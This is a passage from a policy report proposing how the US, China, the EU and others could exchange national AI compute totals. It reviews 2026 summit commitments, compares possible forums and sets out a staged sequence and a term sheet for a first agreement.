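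The September summit in Washington produced the first written commitments. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, and a channel for communicating about incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts. The Chinese one contains the same two commitments but refers to AI throughout, although the White House had said that the two leaders agreed on the term "super intelligence". This is a small discrepancy, but a compute regime would depend on shared definitions. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is also unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other.

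On 10 November, Bessent said the two governments also expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Nine days later, the presidents met in Shenzhen. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control.

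Trump went further on 20 November, when he told reporters that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us". He did not say what the guardrails would be, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Bessent said the same day that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks contains that agreement, and Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) adds that neither side has explained how it would work.

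All these promises concern incidents, testing or military decisions. Compute reporting would require a regular exchange of figures that both sides calculate the same way, which is a larger commitment than a hotline. The incident channel could still help, because each government will need staff who can receive sensitive messages from the other.

### Where governments and companies stand

Trump's statements on AI rules conflict. In Shenzhen he said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation", but he also said that the technology has "some bad elements" and needs watching. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* cites a Fox News report in which he said that both leaders want regulations. KJZZ reports that his guardrails announcement came amid growing technology outages in the United States, which had led him to replace the White House's cyber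 director.

His dislike of regulation is less of an obstacle to compute reporting than a remark he made in September, since a company that files a report can carry on as before. He said that the United States was at least a year ahead and that "when you're leading, you don't open it up to each other", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. A national total would reveal part of that lead. But he said in November that he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad. To enforce such a ban, officials would need a list of where those companies build, which is much of what a facility report contains.

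Beijing has rejected a slowdown in AI development, and its official statements usually call for development and governance together. It prefers to work through the United Nations and bodies it leads. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists China's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023, its action plan of 2025 and the proposed World AI Cooperation Organization, with headquarters in Shanghai, which Xi personally promoted at a summit in November 2025. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly developing ones, according to Asia Times (2026).

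Reporting is separate from a slowdown, but Chinese officials could reasonably suspect that it would lead to one, because several published designs present reporting as groundwork for limits. A first agreement that includes China should therefore state that it sets no limit on compute. Some Chinese experts are open to narrow cooperation of this kind. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University, for example, argues for practical safety work alongside competition (Xiao, 2026, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*).

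EU law already requires compute estimates for the largest models, so the EU has little to concede on training runs. It would still need new rules to count chips, and a confidentiality arrangement before it could share company data with China. The EU has no seat in the US–China dialogue, and definitions agreed there could conflict with the AI Act. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, has offered the UK as an "honest broker" for a global AI agreement, according to *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026).

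Some AI companies endorsed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026, but that doesn't commit them to declaring their compute. A company could favour a slower race and still object to a form that shows when its next training run begins. Asia Society offers better evidence of what companies will accept. It reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI let the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluate their advanced models, but that many in the industry are uneasy about a newer, classified evaluation process. Its list doesn't include Amazon, Meta or Oracle, three of the five largest owners of AI chips, so the goodwill of the leading developers would not be enough to produce a national chip count.

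### How much the relationship allows

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the modest results of the September summit may already be close to the most that relations allow, VOA reports. China is close enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up, which complicates any cooperation. After Shenzhen, Zhu Feng of Nanjing University told Bloomberg, in an article republished by The Straits Times, that summits were unlikely to change the relationship in substance.

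Events since September mostly support them. The Shenzhen meeting added spoken promises but no new written commitment on AI that either government has explained. Washington restricted rented compute three days before the meeting, and the two countries' trade truce runs out on 10 January 2027. McGuire does think talks can help each side understand the risks and build some confidence. Exchanging definitions, or a total given as a wide range, may fit within the limit he describes, but exchanging named companies' training plans almost certainly doesn't.

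Paul Triolo identified a more practical problem with the incident channel. Each government would need a domestic system that requires its major AI companies to report serious incidents before the two could agree on a threshold for telling each other. His point applies even more strongly to compute. A government may learn of an incident from the victim or the press, but it can't add up privately owned chips unless the owners tell it how many they have. The United States has no federal requirement that owners report this, so American negotiators could currently offer Beijing only an estimate.

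Asia Society finds that no single body in the United States or China has both technical knowledge and authority. CAISI can test models only by agreement, while Bessent's Treasury has political weight but a small staff. In China, the foreign and commerce ministries negotiate but cannot direct the planning commission, the industry ministry or the army. Asia Society expects any lasting arrangement to take at least one to two years.

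This gap should be narrower for compute than for model testing, because counting chips takes much less expertise than judging what a model can do. China's planning commission and industry ministry already deal with computing infrastructure. If neither sends anyone to talks about compute, the Chinese delegation probably has no mandate to supply figures.

The Bureau of Industry and Security, which ran the 2024 survey, is the obvious agency to collect the American data, but it also administers the chip controls. Companies would find the Energy Information Administration, the federal government's energy statistics agency, less threatening, since it can collect data under a confidentiality law that forbids using the data for enforcement. But its powers are open to legal challenge. In early 2024 it began an emergency survey of cryptocurrency miners' electricity use, then dropped the survey and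 agreed to destroy the data after the miners sued. Congress would probably have to give it explicit authority to count chips.

The talks between American and Chinese delegations in Geneva in May 2024 show why the choice of officials matters. The channel did not continue after the change of administration in Washington. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes a mismatch between American technical experts and Chinese political and foreign-policy officials. Asia Society instead blames the use of generalists and diplomats without technical institutions behind them. Both accounts suggest that each side should send people who know the subject and can commit an agency to follow up.

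### Comparing the forums

No existing forum combines the right members, speed and American support.

| Forum | Members | Speed | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–China dialogue | Two countries with about four-fifths of the world's AI compute | Months, while the presidents keep meeting | First exchange of totals |
| G7 with the OECD | Every party except China | Just over a year for the voluntary Hiroshima questionnaire | Drafting definitions |
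| G20 | Every party, plus India, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia and others | One summit a year, by consensus | A mandate that includes China |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Open to all 193 UN members | Yearly discussions | Hearing from host states such as Malaysia and Singapore |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | China and whichever states join | Unknown | Reaching China's partners |

The US–China dialogue is the fastest way to get the two most important totals, but it excludes the EU and depends heavily on two leaders. The G7 could write good definitions within a year or so, but it would risk presenting China with a finished form. In the UN, host states outside the group could take part from the start, but the US is unlikely to accept the UN as the forum for binding rules. It is even less likely to join an organisation based in Shanghai.

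The G20 is the smallest forum in the table that includes every party, but it will probably do little before 2027. Its leaders meet in Miami on 14 and 15 December, at the end of the American G20 presidency. NDTV Profit's *Navigating A Narrowed Agenda* reports that Washington cut 16 working groups to four tracks and made deregulation, energy and technological innovation the main themes. *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (Stan, 2026) reports that a White House official said in September that the United States would press members not to create new AI oversight bodies. The likely meeting between Trump and Xi matters more for compute than the summit's formal agenda does.

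Britain then takes over the presidency and plans a summit in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027. That gives Burnham almost a year to seek his agreement. HuffPost's *Χωρίς ΔΝΤ και Παγκόσμια Τράπεζα η σύνοδος κορυφής των G20* cites an official who expects British priorities to include public debt, financial reform and private investment. AI is not on that list, though the official may have been thinking only of the financial agenda. The United States should chair the G7 that year under the usual rotation, so it will have considerable influence over both groups.

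The tax exchange suggests how to combine them. The OECD drafted country-by-country reporting under a G20 mandate, and China took part in the project as a G20 member on an equal footing with OECD countries. This probably made the finished form easier for Beijing to accept. But the first automatic exchanges took place in 2018, five years after the G20 endorsed the wider tax project. At the recent growth rate of 2.6 times a year, the world's AI compute would grow more than a hundredfold in that time.

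The parties could save time by having the OECD draft compute definitions with Chinese officials taking part, while the United States and China prepare a first exchange of totals through their own dialogue. A common definition of an H100-equivalent need not conflict with the American position, because it doesn't create an oversight body. If the G20 can't agree on a mandate, the authorities could adopt the definitions without one.

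Negotiators must also decide whether to discuss chip controls in the same talks. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told AFP that keeping chip exports in separate meetings might create a better atmosphere. He is probably right for most AI safety topics, but compute reporting is an exception. China will want a promise that nobody will use its figures to tighten the controls, and only the officials responsible for those controls can make that promise credible. Technical staff could settle the definitions alone, and the chip-control officials could join when the talks turn to how the data will be used.

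### A sequence with a test for each stage

The United States and the Soviet Union exchanged totals before they accepted inspections. They signed an agreed list of their missile launchers and heavy bombers, about 2,280 American and 2,500 Soviet, with the SALT II treaty in 1979. Each side relied on satellites and other intelligence until a 1987 treaty introduced on-site inspections. The comparison is imperfect because missile silos are much easier to see than AI chips, but it shows that rivals can find totals worth having even without inspections.

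The sequence below follows the same order. The tests and dates are illustrative.

| Stage | What the parties do | Test for moving on | Possible date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common definitions | Agree on a table of chips, a way to count FLOP and a facility threshold | All six authorities convert ten fictional filings into the same chip total, and their FLOP figures differ by less than 5% | End of 2027 |
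| Trial exchange of national totals | Exchange each country's total every quarter, as a range | The United States, China and at least three others file on time for four quarters and answer questions about their figures | End of 2028 |
| Run notifications | Collect notices at home and exchange run identifiers and ranges | For a year, nine in ten of the large runs that later become public had a notice, and 95% of identifiers match | End of 2029 |
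| Checks | Compare delivery records, question satellite findings and host visits | The unexplained gap in each major party's chip account stays below a tenth of its total | From 2030 |

The first test uses fictional filings so that no government has to reveal anything to take part. If one authority compares chips by 16-bit speed and another by 8-bit speed, their totals will differ, and the parties can correct the mismatch before it affects a real figure.

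The parties also have to agree on which of them counts each site. If Amazon owns a cluster in Germany, the American and European authorities might both include it. The simplest rule is to count chips where they are located, and to add a separate line for sites that a party's companies own in countries outside the regime. Amazon's German cluster would then appear only in the EU's total, while an Amazon cluster in Malaysia would appear on the separate American line.

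The United States might not need a new law to take part in the trial exchange. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own most of the country's AI compute, and an agency could ask them for voluntary figures. The total would be incomplete, but a trial is the right time to find out how much is missing. Permanent reporting would still require legislation.

No government will want to disclose its range first, but the cryptographic commitments described earlier would let them all disclose together. On 1 March, each authority sends the others a fingerprint of its range combined with a random number. On 2 March, all of them send the range and the number, and everyone checks that these match the fingerprint, so nobody can change a figure after seeing the others. An authority could still refuse to reveal its range on 2 March, but its partners would notice at once and could leave it out of the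 next exchange.

Governments would learn little from the first figures that they could not already estimate. With ranges that double at each step, China might report 1.5 to 3 million H100-equivalents and the United States 12 to 24 million. The American total could be from 4 to 16 times the Chinese one, while Epoch AI estimates that it is about seven times. The reports would become more useful later, when a country moved up a range sooner than outsiders expected or could not explain why its figure differed from their estimates.

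Run notifications come third because they are more sensitive than totals and much harder to check. Each developer would notify its own authority before a run, and foreign governments would receive only the coarse details, after the run. To apply the test, officials would list the models made public that year that outsiders estimate to be well above the threshold, then check for matching notices. Passing would be encouraging but not conclusive, because the test would miss models that are never released.

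This sequence may be too slow. If capacity keeps growing at the recent rate, by the start of 2030, when the checks could begin, it will be about 18 times as large as it is now. The parties could shorten the wait by starting the registry of serial numbers during the first stage. But starting the other checks early would probably drive China away before it had filed anything, and American companies might resist too.

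The schedule also has to allow for Trump leaving office in January 2029. His successor might drop the dialogue, just as Trump's administration let the Geneva channel lapse. The dialogue would be more likely to survive if officials who stay in their posts had already completed a year of exchanges than if it rested on a promise between two presidents.

If a stage fails, the response should depend on which party caused it. If China stopped filing totals, the other five authorities would still cover more than 72% of the world's AI compute and could continue among themselves. Without the United States, the figures would leave out most of that compute, and the remaining parties would do better to keep the common definitions and wait.

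### A term sheet for a first version

This term sheet is original to this report, and no government has proposed or adopted it. It covers the first two stages and prepares for the third.

| Term | First version | Reason | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parties | The United States, China, Japan, Canada, the UK and the EU as one | They hold most of the world's AI compute | The American or Chinese total is missing for two quarters |
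| Purpose | Knowing each other's capacity, with no limits on compute | China rejects a slowdown and the United States rejects global regulation | Negotiators start trading figures for caps |
| Forum | OECD drafting with China present, under a G20 mandate if possible | China accepted the tax form after taking part in a similar process | China receives only finished drafts |
| Who reports | Chip owners, to their national authority | Secrecy laws make direct foreign reporting difficult | Owners move chips into subsidiaries that don't report |
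| Facility threshold | 12 million TPP, adding up smaller sites with the same owner | Companies already use this figure for American export rules | Many sites report 700 to 750 H100s |
| National total | Quarterly, in H100-equivalents at 16-bit speed, without chip makers' names | It hides how many restricted chips China holds | Authorities get different totals from the same test filing |
| Precision | Ranges that double at each step | They show trends while hiding single sites | After a year, no authority can name a question that a report prompted |
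| Military compute | Included in the total, with a commitment to the site list | Exempting it could hide millions of chips | Military capacity grows much faster than defence budgets |
| Training runs | Notices to the home authority above 10²⁶ FLOP, not yet exchanged | Foreign governments could not check them | Authorities learn of large runs from the press |
| Route | Simultaneous exchange between authorities, with no secretariat yet | Washington opposes new AI bodies | An authority sends a fingerprint but not the figure |
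| Checks | Written questions and protected channels for employees | Both are possible without new technology | The same questions stay unanswered for two quarters |
| Use of data | No use for export controls or sanctions; a new compute control lets its target suspend reports for two quarters | China has little reason to trust a promise alone | A party suspends its reports every year |
| Incentive | Only authorities that file receive the others' totals | Information is the main thing the largest parties can offer each other | A party stops filing and doesn't miss the data |
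| Review | After two years, including whether to allow visits to undeclared sites | The IAEA waited 25 years and needed a scandal to get such powers | The parties postpone the review |
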